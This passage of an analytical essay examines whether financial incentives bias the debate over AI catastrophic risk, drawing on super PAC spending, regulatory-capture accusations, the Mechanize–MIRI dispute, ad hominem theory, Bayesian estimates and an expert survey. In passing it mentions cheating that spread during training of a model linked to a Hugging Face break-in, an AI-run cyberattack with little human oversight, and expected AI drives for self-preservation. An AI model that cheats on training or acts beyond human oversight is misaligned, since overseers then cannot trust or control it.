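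Sutton's four steps are a forecast, and many advocates would accept most of it. An advocate who agreed with all four could conclude that alignment research is urgent, because people will have only a limited time to influence what their successors want. Sutton and such an advocate would disagree about whether a world run by machines would be a loss. Yampolskiy lists the view that it would not be, "Let the Smarter Beings Win", among the ethical objections rather than the technical ones.

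The charge based on Sutton's values does not apply to most other critics. Pinker wants AI to stay under human control, and LeCun expects designers to build limits into it. Both reject the idea that intelligence brings a drive for power, and Pinker doubts that intelligence is a single quantity, so they would dispute the last step of Sutton's argument.

### Tobacco, oil and the accusation of denial

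Baum's main concern was that companies might copy the tobacco industry. After researchers linked smoking to cancer in the 1950s, the industry promoted the idea that the science was unresolved and that governments should therefore not regulate. Other industries later used the same strategy over acid rain, global warming and toxic chemicals. Baum called scepticism "intellectual" when it aims at a better understanding of the subject and "politicized" when it has some other purpose. He accepted that one statement can have both purposes.

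He did not think this had happened to AI on any scale by 2018. The sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and a survey of 45 projects to build general AI found only two that dismissed concerns about risk. But he expected companies to have a strong motive to spread doubt once the technology became profitable and regulation threatened the profits. He also noticed that employees of technology companies donated mainly to Democrats while the companies were shifting towards Republicans, and inferred that staff might oppose a campaign of doubt that their employers supported.

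Yampolskiy goes further and compares some critics to people who deny climate change. He reserves "denial" for those who dismiss the risks of existing systems, and accepts "skepticism" as a fairer word for doubts about superintelligence, where the evidence is weaker. His comparison holds only if critics are contradicting a scientific consensus. The consensus on climate change rests on decades of measurements, while for AI Yampolskiy points to open letters and industry coalitions, which show that many people are worried but not that they are right.

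He also discounts the opinions of psychologists, web developers and even most AI researchers, because none of them specialise in AI safety. Specialists know the arguments better, but people usually choose to specialise in AI safety because they already think the danger is serious, and their careers then depend on others thinking so too. If only specialists were allowed to judge the danger, the judges would have a conflict of interest of their own.

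The most specific accusation concerns *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. It argued that governments should meet a high standard of evidence before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that five of the 17 had links to industry that the article did not disclose. One was vice-president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies including World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" and that the article reflected only their personal views, but it did not name the companies.

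That omission was a fault, because readers of a policy article should be able to see who might profit from it. But it does not show that industry wrote the argument. Twelve of the co-authors had no such links, according to this account, and they reached the same conclusion. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as one group. Their stronger point is that if governments wait for evidence before requiring companies to disclose anything, the companies can withhold the evidence that would justify acting.

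"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" illustrates the danger of demanding more evidence before acting with three quotations, and invites readers to guess their origins. One is from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing an AI bill in California. All three say that the evidence does not yet justify action. The resemblance is striking, but people say the same about dangers that turn out to be imaginary, so it doesn't show whether the danger from AI is real. The tobacco and oil cases were so damning because there was evidence that companies had contradicted what their own scientists knew. AI companies have mostly done the reverse, since several of their leaders say in public that the technology could be catastrophic.

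### Political spending in 2025 and 2026

Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began in August 2025 with $100 million and backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Super PACs are committees that may spend without limit on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network favors light regulation, and an affiliated non-profit has campaigned for a single national standard instead of separate state laws. Public First, which supports stricter rules, started some months later to counter Leading the Future.

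The table's election figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its donor details come from Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) and Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to an affiliated non-profit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
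| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost. The difference in win rates is weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Candidates also do not always agree with the donors who back them. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship after declaring support for state AI rules that its donors oppose.

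Anthropic (2026) states that its two $20 million gifts went to Public First Action, the non-profit arm, for public education and policy work, and that the group cannot use them to influence elections. The gifts can still support campaigns indirectly. If a group wants to spend $40 million on education and $40 million on campaigns, a gift restricted to education frees other donors' money for the campaigns. But Anthropic is not the group's only donor. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group had raised that much by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only the first $20 million. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) describes a separate committee through which Anthropic's staff can each give up to $5,000 per year.

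The Brockmans had planned to give the super PAC Leading the Future another $25 million, but dropped the plan in September 2026. Brockman complained in an internal message, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction for the company's staff. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes the decision to pressure from employees. Seven of them had already given a total of more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, an opposing super PAC that favours tighter safety rules, according to Fearn (2026). Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that Anthropic's staff and executives gave to the same side.

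This division resembles the one Baum described in 2018. It also counts against the idea that money alone decides what people think, because Brockman and the seven donors all have reason to want OpenAI to prosper. But they stand to gain very different amounts, and the researchers among them may owe their jobs to concern about risk.

OpenAI says that it has never given money to a super PAC and that Brockman's donations are personal. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, advised on Leading the Future when it was being set up, but a company spokeswoman says in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* that he is not currently involved. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance accuses industry leaders of claiming to support regulation while financing its opponents. Brockman wrote in a 2025 post that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation".

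The spending shows that some wealthy people want lighter rules, but not that they think the risk is small, let alone that money made them think so. Brockman's company warns of catastrophic risks, and someone can oppose a particular law because it seems badly designed or would slow American companies down. Leading the Future is therefore a good example of an industry defending its interests, but it doesn't fit the tobacco strategy well, because that strategy depends on spreading doubt about the danger.

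The advocates also had money, and Public First spent more on the midterms than its rival. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats the two sides as parts of one effort by AI companies and investors, who had together given more than $180 million. That describes where the money came from better than what it was for, since the networks spent over $20 million fighting each other over Bores. The side that wants fewer rules still has two advantages. First, its donors also give heavily elsewhere. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the total from Andreessen and Horowitz at $116 million, mainly for Republicans. Second, a dollar spent on blocking regulation can achieve more than one spent on passing it, because a bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto.

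### Regulatory capture

Critics argue that advocates profit from fear. Andreessen gave this charge its best-known form in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which borrows an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. Bans on alcohol in the United States benefited both Baptists, who sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, and bootleggers, who made money selling it illegally. In Andreessen's comparison, the Baptists are sincere believers in AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He also suspects anyone who receives a salary or a grant for spreading alarm. According to the theory, many advocates are honest, but the bootleggers will get what they want anyway because the honest advocates make their case for them.

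Economists call the outcome regulatory capture, meaning that rules come to serve the companies they govern. Suppose every developer has to spend $10 million a year on testing and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. The large company may gain more from the start-up's failure than it pays for its own tests. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, but that doesn't protect every competitor. For example, a company that lets anyone download its models couldn't comply with a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model.

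In November 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, LeCun said that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten politicians into regulating open models out of existence. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* quotes David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The company's flotation a year later gave the charge new force. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, calls the flotation the culmination of a long campaign to rig the industry's rules. He adds that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, helps fund a centre that places journalists in major newsrooms to cover AI.

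Anthropic's proposals partly support the charge. The company wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, and measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Both would hurt Anthropic's Chinese rivals and do Anthropic little harm. But it also wants governments to be able to fine developers for unsafe practices and to block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. These powers would apply first to the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. An executive who cared only about market share would ask for the export controls and the measures against distillation, but not for fines or the power to block models, unless he expected those never to become law.

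The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* raises that possibility from the left. The article compares AI companies to oil producers that, after years of playing down global warming, announced support for a climate agreement and for a carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to introduce. On this view, Amodei's proposals are safe to make because they are unlikely to pass under Trump. Both sides therefore use the fossil-fuel industry as a warning, Yampolskiy as an example of paid doubt and the New Republic as an example of paid concern. The two accusations against Anthropic are also in tension, because regulatory capture would benefit the company only if the rules pass, while empty promises would be safe only if they don't.

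LeCun's attacks on Amodei have become more personal. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reports that in June 2025 he said a man who warns of doom while building ever more powerful AI must either be "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or have a huge superiority complex. In October 2026 he told Fortune that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant the agenda of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the movement's largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

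LeCun's list leaves out Dario Amodei's explanation that others will build the technology anyway and a careful company should get there first. Someone can believe this honestly, but it is also what a person who wanted to build AI would like to believe, so the incentive objection applies to Amodei at least as well as to the critics. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has no doubt that the danger is real but is not convinced by the argument for continuing to develop AI.

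### Whether warnings are marketing

Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, urged readers in September 2026 to be cautious about the industry's warnings and not to treat AI companies as the most trustworthy sources on where their technology is heading. The suspicion behind this view is that a warning can also serve as advertising, because a company that says its product might end the world is also telling investors and customers that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which is something they pay for.

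The obvious reply is that telling the public a product may kill everyone is a strange way to sell it, since people who believed the warning would have good reason to shut the company down. A company that wants to advertise its model's power can talk about the theorems it has proved or the drugs it might discover, without mentioning extinction. Warnings have also come from people with nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and he still thinks there is a significant chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

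Experience in 2026 supports parts of both views. Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite years of dire predictions from its chief executive. In Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, the investor Paul Kedrosky compares them to people boarding the last plane out of Saigon, because they are nervous about what is coming and want to make money first. For those buyers, at least, fear and demand went together. The wider public reacted differently. By election day two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and dozens of Democrats had won after campaigning against technology companies. Voters also disliked data centres, so not all of that anger came from talk of extinction, but if the warnings were meant as marketing, they had little success with the public.

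The marketing theory is more convincing about Anthropic than about the industry. Anthropic has a reputation for caution, which gives it an advantage over its rivals as long as customers believe that AI is dangerous. But its stance may also hurt it. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), the company's second gift to Public First Action could reignite its feud with the White House. Anthropic says its concern is sincere, but its leaders' motives can't be inferred from either the advantage or the possible harm.

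Jacob Coxon's resignation raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Wilcox notes that his warning looked spontaneous until reporters learned that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for him. This shows that Coxon wanted a large audience, but so would a sincere person who thought everyone might die before 2030.

### Mechanize and MIRI

Both charges came up in the argument over *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay in which the three founders of Mechanize attack the case that AI will cause human extinction. One reader commented on the forum copy that the essay's arguments were reasonable but that he found it hard to read in good faith, because Mechanize aims to automate all valuable work in the economy. He said he would have taken the same points more seriously from philosophers or from researchers with no such business.

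Another reader answered that the same charge applies to the essay's targets, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. By this reader's figures, MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. If they announced that the risk was very low, donations would probably stop and both would lose their jobs. The reader thought their motive might even be stronger than that of the Mechanize founders, who could use their technical skills in safety work, while experience of arguing about doom is hard to use anywhere else.

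Others disputed almost every part of this. Soares had been a software engineer at Microsoft and Google and could return to the industry. His salary was low by the industry's standards. One OpenAI team that studies dangerous capabilities was offering starting salaries of $310,000 to $460,000 before shares. Mechanize's founders, by contrast, could become billionaires if it succeeds. A sceptic replied that these comparisons only show how well the whole field pays. Few other charitable causes pay researchers so much, so people on both sides gain from the belief that AI matters enormously.

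People in this dispute often confuse how much someone earns with how much they would lose by changing their mind. Yudkowsky would lose nothing if he could earn the same $600,000 elsewhere, but $500,000 a year if he could earn only $100,000. If a Mechanize founder's shares have a one in fifty chance of being worth $1 billion, they are worth $20 million on average. If publicly changing his mind cut that chance by a tenth, he would lose $2 million on average, as much as Yudkowsky would lose in four years in the second case. If it didn't affect the company, he would lose nothing. Nobody in the dispute knew any of these quantities, and small changes to them reverse the answer to who has more to lose.

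In his own defense, one of the essay's co-authors said he had expressed doubts about AI risk in hundreds of posts and conversations since at least 2023, and had no plan to start an AI company until shortly before Mechanize began. He conceded that he stood to gain far more from his views than Yudkowsky did, but said that if money were his motive, he could have kept quiet and spent the time building the company. He thought friends and colleagues influence people much more than money does.

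This is a good answer to the accusation that he adopted his views for profit, but a weaker one to the accusation that profit keeps him from revising them. As another reader pointed out, motivated reasoning is largely self-deception, and people will give up a lot to keep a flattering story about themselves. The remark about friends and colleagues also broadens the problem, because it applies to Mechanize's founders, effective altruists and everyone else who mixes mostly with people who agree with them.

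Yudkowsky also replied that he had received a one-off gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his salary, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He had already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told its main financial supporter, who had been paying for a rapid attempt to build advanced AI, that alignment might be necessary. In the early 2020s he announced that alignment research would not succeed in time and that MIRI would mostly turn to warning the public. Based on this history, he concluded that he would probably keep his job if he changed the mission again.

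The 2001 change is the better evidence, because he risked losing a donor who wanted something else. But both changes were towards greater concern about AI, so neither tested whether MIRI's present donors would keep paying him if he concluded that the danger was small. The gift would matter more in that case, because it makes him less dependent on their reaction. The Mechanize founders have not faced an equivalent test either. They formed their doubts before they had a company to lose, and have not had to choose between their doubts and the company since.

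## How much a speaker's motive tells us about the risk

Suppose a leaked diary proved that a critic had called the risk from AI overstated only to protect the value of his shares. Readers would have good reason to distrust his next statement, but the risk would be as large or as small as before. How much the discovery should change their view of AI depends on whether they had relied on his word or on an argument they could check for themselves.

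### Explaining a belief instead of testing it

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing, when he saw a snake seize its own tail. Later experiments confirmed the ring, even though a daydream is poor evidence for a chemical structure.

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, named one version of this mistake "Bulverism" in an essay that first appeared in 1941. In his story, the father of a boy called Ezekiel Bulver maintains that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and the boy's mother answers that he says so because he is a man. The boy concludes that "refutation is no necessary part of argument" (quoted in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, 2017). He need only assume that his opponent is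 wrong and then explain the error. One of Lewis's own examples, repeated in Carson's *Evading The Issue* (1984), is a Marxist who says that people believe in economic freedom only because they belong to the class that profits from it. Replacing economic freedom with light regulation of AI gives a common form of the incentive objection.

Lewis thought that motives sometimes matter. If a man believes he has a large balance at the bank, he wrote, the only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to work through the sum. If the arithmetic is wrong, his wishes may explain the mistake. This advice is less useful for judging an estimate of p(doom) or a company's account of its unpublished tests, because readers can't check either one the way they could check the man's arithmetic.

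The philosopher Douglas Walton studied personal attacks in argument and thought that some of them are reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* defines the circumstantial ad hominem as the charge that self-interest, not good evidence, supports a person's position. In its example, someone rejects factory owners' studies of their own pollution as self-serving, although the studies may be sound. Walton, whose terms differ from those of many textbooks, calls that charge a bias attack. His *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010) uses "circumstantial" for the charge that a speaker's conduct contradicts his argument, as when a child tells a parent who warns against cigarettes, "You smoke yourself."

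A circumstantial attack, in Walton's sense, is the complaint that a speaker's views do not fit his situation. Yann LeCun made this kind of attack when he criticized Dario Amodei for building the technology he warns about. A bias attack is almost the opposite, the complaint that the speaker's views fit his situation too well. The reader who distrusted Mechanize's founders because they profit from automation made this kind.

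Walton suggests four questions for judging a circumstantial attack:

1. Do the speaker's commitments really conflict?
2. Can the speaker explain the conflict?
3. Does the argument depend on the speaker's credibility?
4. Does the attacker conclude only that the speaker is less credible, or that the speaker's conclusion is false?

The smoking parent can answer the second question by saying that nicotine is addictive and that she has tried to stop. Amodei tries to give the same kind of answer when he says that others will build the technology anyway. The third and fourth questions also apply to charges of self-interest. If the parent can show her child medical evidence of damaged lungs, her own habit is irrelevant to that evidence. Her habit also could not show that smoking is safe.

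Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, discuss an example of a bias attack. Wilma argues that reports about acid rain are exaggerated and that action would cost too much, and Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton consider this a useful contribution, especially if Wilma had kept quiet about her position. But if she had argued that acid rain is a serious problem, Bob could have asked why she helps to run a company that causes it. They call her predicament the Houtlosser Dilemma. If such attacks were decisive, people like Wilma could not take part in the discussion. Krabbe and Walton therefore hold that Wilma has to answer the attack but must be given a chance to do so, for example by citing an independent agency's investigation.

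Employees of AI companies face the same dilemma. If they say the risk is small, they seem to be protecting the value of their shares, and if they say it is large, they seem to be hypocrites or advertisers. But they know more than outsiders about unreleased models, so ignoring them would mean losing some of the most useful evidence.

### What listeners have to take on trust

Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, holds that a speaker's vested interest can justify doubt about premises that the audience has only the speaker's word for. He doubts that it can ever justify rejecting the inference from the premises to the conclusion, since the audience can check that inference for itself.

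Anyone can check LeCun's argument that long answers from a language model must go wrong, by working through the calculation and by looking at long machine-written proofs to see whether mistakes are always fatal. His company sells a rival approach, but that makes no difference to either check. By contrast, outsiders have to rely largely on OpenAI's account of how cheating spread during the training of the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. Evan Hubinger's p(doom) can be checked only in part. Readers can assess any reasons he gives for it, but the step from those reasons to that particular figure rests on his judgement.

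A checkable argument can still mislead by leaving things out. Suppose a company lists 10 safety tests its model passed. Every result may be accurate, but the list is much less reassuring if the company ran 40 tests and the model failed the other 30. Someone who knows the company had a reason to be selective should ask how many tests it ran.

In an essay from a philosophy laboratory at Boston University, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues describe the same problem among people who dislike AI. They suspect AI executives of believing their own hype, but they also suspect academics and artists, whose livelihoods AI threatens, of accepting weak arguments against it. Those arguments concern unreliability, environmental damage and copyright, not alignment, but self-interest could bias people in any part of the dispute. Kumar and colleagues argue that such critics often give accurate but incomplete information.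 They add that this refutes nothing, and spend most of the essay on the arguments themselves. Although their stake could distort their judgement, the academics and artists also know a great deal about the institutions that AI may damage.

An unfounded accusation can harm a speaker even after it has been corrected. Bondy describes work by the philosopher Audrey Yap on attacks that rely on prejudice, such as the claim that a woman must be bad at reasoning. Such an attack can make her seem less credible even to listeners who recognise that it is baseless. If accusations of greed work in a similar way, a critic who successfully answers one may still seem less credible to some of the audience.

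### Bayes' rule and the paid critic

For statements that people do have to take on trust, Bayes' rule shows how large the discount should be. Let "small" mean that the risk from misaligned AI is small and "large" that it is large. After hearing a critic call the risk overstated, a listener should believe that it is small with probability

*P*(small | "overstated") = *P*("overstated" | small) × *P*(small) ÷ [*P*("overstated" | small) × *P*(small) + *P*("overstated" | large) × *P*(large)]

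where *P*("overstated" | small) is the probability that the critic would say this if the risk really were small. All the probabilities below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the risk is small, and that an unpaid critic would call the concerns "overstated" with probability 0.8 if the risk is small and 0.3 if it is large. Hearing this critic say so should raise the listener's estimate to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.15), or about 73 per cent. A critic whose income depends on AI would say it with probability 0.95 if the risk is small and 0.85 if it is large, because someone in that job would say it almost regardless of the facts. Hearing it from this critic should raise the estimate only to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.425), or about 53 per cent.

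The motive makes the testimony much weaker evidence that the risk is overstated, but it does not make it evidence that the risk is large. The paid critic is still slightly more likely to say "overstated" when it is true than when it is false, by a ratio of 1.12, compared with 2.67 for the unpaid critic. If paid critics formed their opinions independently, nine of them would together count for about as much as one unpaid critic. But they may work for the same company or repeat the same essay, in which case nine of them may count for little more than one paid critic.

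A listener who thought it 50 per cent likely that the risk is small, and who lowers that figure after hearing a paid critic, has therefore made a mistake, unless the payment is itself evidence. It could be evidence if the company paying knows more than the public about how dangerous its product is. Suppose such a company would fund a campaign of reassurance with probability 0.6 if the risk is large and 0.2 if it is small. Learning that the campaign exists should then lower the listener's belief that the risk is small from 50 to 25 per cent, and hearing one of its paid speakers raises it only to about 27 per cent. But a company that sincerely thought the danger imaginary might fund the same campaign to avoid pointless rules. If the company were equally likely to fund it whether the risk was large or small, the listener would learn nothing about the risk from the campaign's existence.

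### Testimony against interest

A warning from someone who loses by giving it deserves more weight than the same warning from a bystander. Suppose the unpaid critic above calls the risk serious instead of overstated, which would happen with probability 0.2 if the risk is small and 0.7 if it is large. That warning would lower the listener's probability that the risk is small from 50 per cent to 22. An AI company's employee who would lose a well-paid job by speaking out might do so with probability 0.05 if the risk is small and 0.3 if it is large. Her warning would lower the same 50 per cent to 14. She is less likely than the bystander to speak in either case, but she would be especially unlikely to give up her job over a danger she did not believe in.

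| Speaker and statement | Probability if the risk is small | Probability if the risk is large | Belief that the risk is small, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid critic: "overstated" | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73% |
| Paid critic: "overstated" | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% |
| Unpaid bystander: "serious" | 0.20 | 0.70 | 22% |
| Employee who loses by warning: "serious" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 14% |
| The same employee if warnings also pay: "serious" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 38% |

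*All probabilities are illustrative.*

In the last row, a warning also brings rewards, such as fame, a book contract or a post at a well-funded charity. These make the employee more likely to speak out whatever she has seen, but they raise her chance of doing so most when the risk is small, because she would otherwise almost never speak. Her warning is then weaker evidence of risk than the bystander's. If the rewards made her equally likely to warn in both cases, her warning would be no evidence at all. Jacob Coxon's resignation involved both a loss and a reward, since he gave up his job at Anthropic and gained a huge audience.

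People can still disagree about the result, because they can choose probabilities that suit them. An advocate might think the paid critic would say "overstated" with probability 0.94 even if the risk is large, which would make the statement almost worthless as evidence. A friend of the critic might put that probability at 0.5, in which case the statement would raise the listener's belief to about 66 per cent. Settling the disagreement would require measuring how much being paid changes people's conclusions.

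### Measured effects of sponsorship

Medical researchers have measured how industry sponsorship relates to the outcomes of drug and device studies. A 2017 Cochrane review (a systematic survey of the evidence) by Andreas Lundh and colleagues covered 75 papers on the subject. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results about 1.27 times as often as other studies, and reached favourable conclusions about 1.34 times as often. Their conclusions also agreed less often with their own results.

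Poor methods did not explain the difference. The reviewers found that the two groups of studies did equally well on most of the usual quality criteria, and that the industry studies more often did well on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But a company can influence a result in ways these criteria miss, such as by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. It may also fund trials mainly of drugs that already look promising, in which case some of the difference would exist even if every researcher were impartial.

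The effect can be much larger when researchers interpret other people's evidence. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles about the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with ten of the other 75.

Because passive smoking is harmful, we can use these figures in Bayes' rule as the probability that a reviewer says "harmless" when it is false. For reviewers with industry links, that probability was about 94 per cent. Even if they would always have said "harmless" when it was true, hearing it from one of them should have raised a 50 per cent belief that passive smoking is harmless to no more than 52 per cent. The same conclusion from a reviewer without such links could have raised it to as much as 88 per cent. It is therefore not far-fetched to suppose, as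 in the example above, that a paid critic says "overstated" with probability 0.85 when the risk is large.

Claims about AI catastrophe resemble those review articles more than they resemble drug trials, because the evidence is scattered and people have to decide how much weight to give each part. This is a reason to expect money to have a substantial effect, but we can't assume the effect is the same size as in the reviews. The tobacco industry had organised a campaign to dispute the science, whereas AI companies pay people who warn as well as people who reassure. Medical researchers could also compare sponsored and independent work on similar treatments and eventually find out who was right, but nobody can count how often paid critics have been wrong about extinction.

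Researchers could make the comparison on narrower questions. If companies' own tests consistently found less deception than outsiders' tests of the same models, that would be a sponsorship effect like those found in medical research. Readers would then have a basis for deciding how far to discount a company's next results, which is more useful than being generally suspicious of everyone who owns shares.

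### What a survey of 111 experts found

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) provides evidence about who thinks the risk is overstated. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 of them (about 10 per cent) took part. They rated their familiarity with terms from machine learning and AI safety, and their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. They then read a short passage and rated the statements again.

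Field describes two clusters of opinion. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that catastrophic risk is overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and want technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters are based on correlations between answers. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Many participants must therefore have held a mixture of the two outlooks.

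The totals show some of that mixture. Before the reading, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both, so they thought the risks overstated but still worth researchers' concern.

Participants who were less familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more sceptical of the risk. Sixty-three per cent of participants had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, the supervision of highly capable AI, 15 per cent thought that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Participants who knew about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think the risk overstated, but this correlation was weaker, at −0.23.

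The averages by employer are the part of the survey closest to the incentive objection.

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
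| AI better than the best scientists is too far away to worry about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

Industry participants were a little more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, as the incentive objection predicts. But they disagreed more strongly than either academics or safety researchers with the statement that safety work is a waste of time, even though such work delays their employers' products. They also had less confidence than academics in the off switch. If their salaries dictated their opinions, we would expect them to give the reassuring answer every time.

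These differences may be due to chance, because the sample is small. Field's percentages for each profession imply that the 111 respondents included about 18 people from industry and ten safety researchers. But every industry average in his results is a whole number divided by 14, and every safety average is a whole number divided by seven, so probably only 14 people from industry and seven safety researchers answered these questions. If two of the 14 had disagreed that the risks are overstated instead of agreeing, the gap between industry and academia would have almost disappeared. Estimated from the spread of answers in the whole sample, the 95 per cent interval is about −0.4 to +1.0 for that gap and about −1.1 to +0.3 for the difference on the question about wasted time. Either difference could be zero or in the opposite direction.

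The contrast with the safety researchers is too large to dismiss as chance, but most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety. Their worry about catastrophe is therefore unsurprising, and the result cannot show whether their jobs caused it. The same fellowship paid for the survey. That is a good reason to look carefully at how Field recruited people and worded his questions, which he describes in detail, but not to reject his figures.

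A survey with this design could not establish a motive, even with thousands of replies. Field recorded people's occupations at one moment, but did not ask what they earned, whether they owned shares, or what they had believed before they took the job. The nine in ten who did not reply to his email may also differ from those who did, perhaps because people with strong views on AI risk are more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. The respondents all answered before the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026, which may have changed their minds about how far away such systems are.

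### Other explanations of the same pattern

If a larger survey did confirm that people in industry worry less, money would be only one possible reason. Another is that engineers who think AI could kill everyone may refuse to work for a company that builds it. The company would then employ mostly people who aren't worried, even if nobody ever changed their mind. Selection can also work the other way, as at Anthropic, where many staff joined because they were worried.

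Differences in knowledge could have the same result. Engineers in industry regularly see systems fail and repair them, which may make the next fault look repairable too, while safety researchers study the behaviour of systems that do not exist yet. Field found that the safety researchers knew more about safety terms but slightly less about some harder ideas in machine learning. He suggests that unfamiliarity with the safety literature may cause much of the scepticism, but worry could equally lead people to read that literature. His experiment gives little support to his suggestion. He randomly assigned participants to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or a news article that did not mention catastrophe, and found no clear difference in how their opinions changed. However, a few minutes' reading is a weak substitute for knowing a field, and only 87 people reached this part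 of the study.

Loyalty to a group can lead people to share an opinion even when nobody pays them to hold it. Kumar and colleagues argue that in some intellectual circles hostility to AI has become a sign of moral seriousness, and that people who depart from the consensus risk a public scolding. Similar pressure could favour AI at a company whose staff admire its founders, or favour concern about AI at a research institute whose staff have all read the same warnings. Taking opinions from colleagues isn't necessarily irrational, because colleagues often know things. But ten colleagues who have persuaded one another provide much less evidence than ten people who reached the same view separately.

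Another explanation is that people who believe AI may kill everyone have an obvious reason to write books, found organisations and answer objections, while people who believe the danger is remote have no such reason and usually turn to another subject. Sceptics of AI risk call this a motivation gap and compare it with religion, where missionaries go from door to door but most atheists don't, because they think little depends on converting anyone. The people who do publish attacks on concern about AI therefore tend to have some further motive, such as money, politics, dislike of the people involved or enjoyment of a fight.

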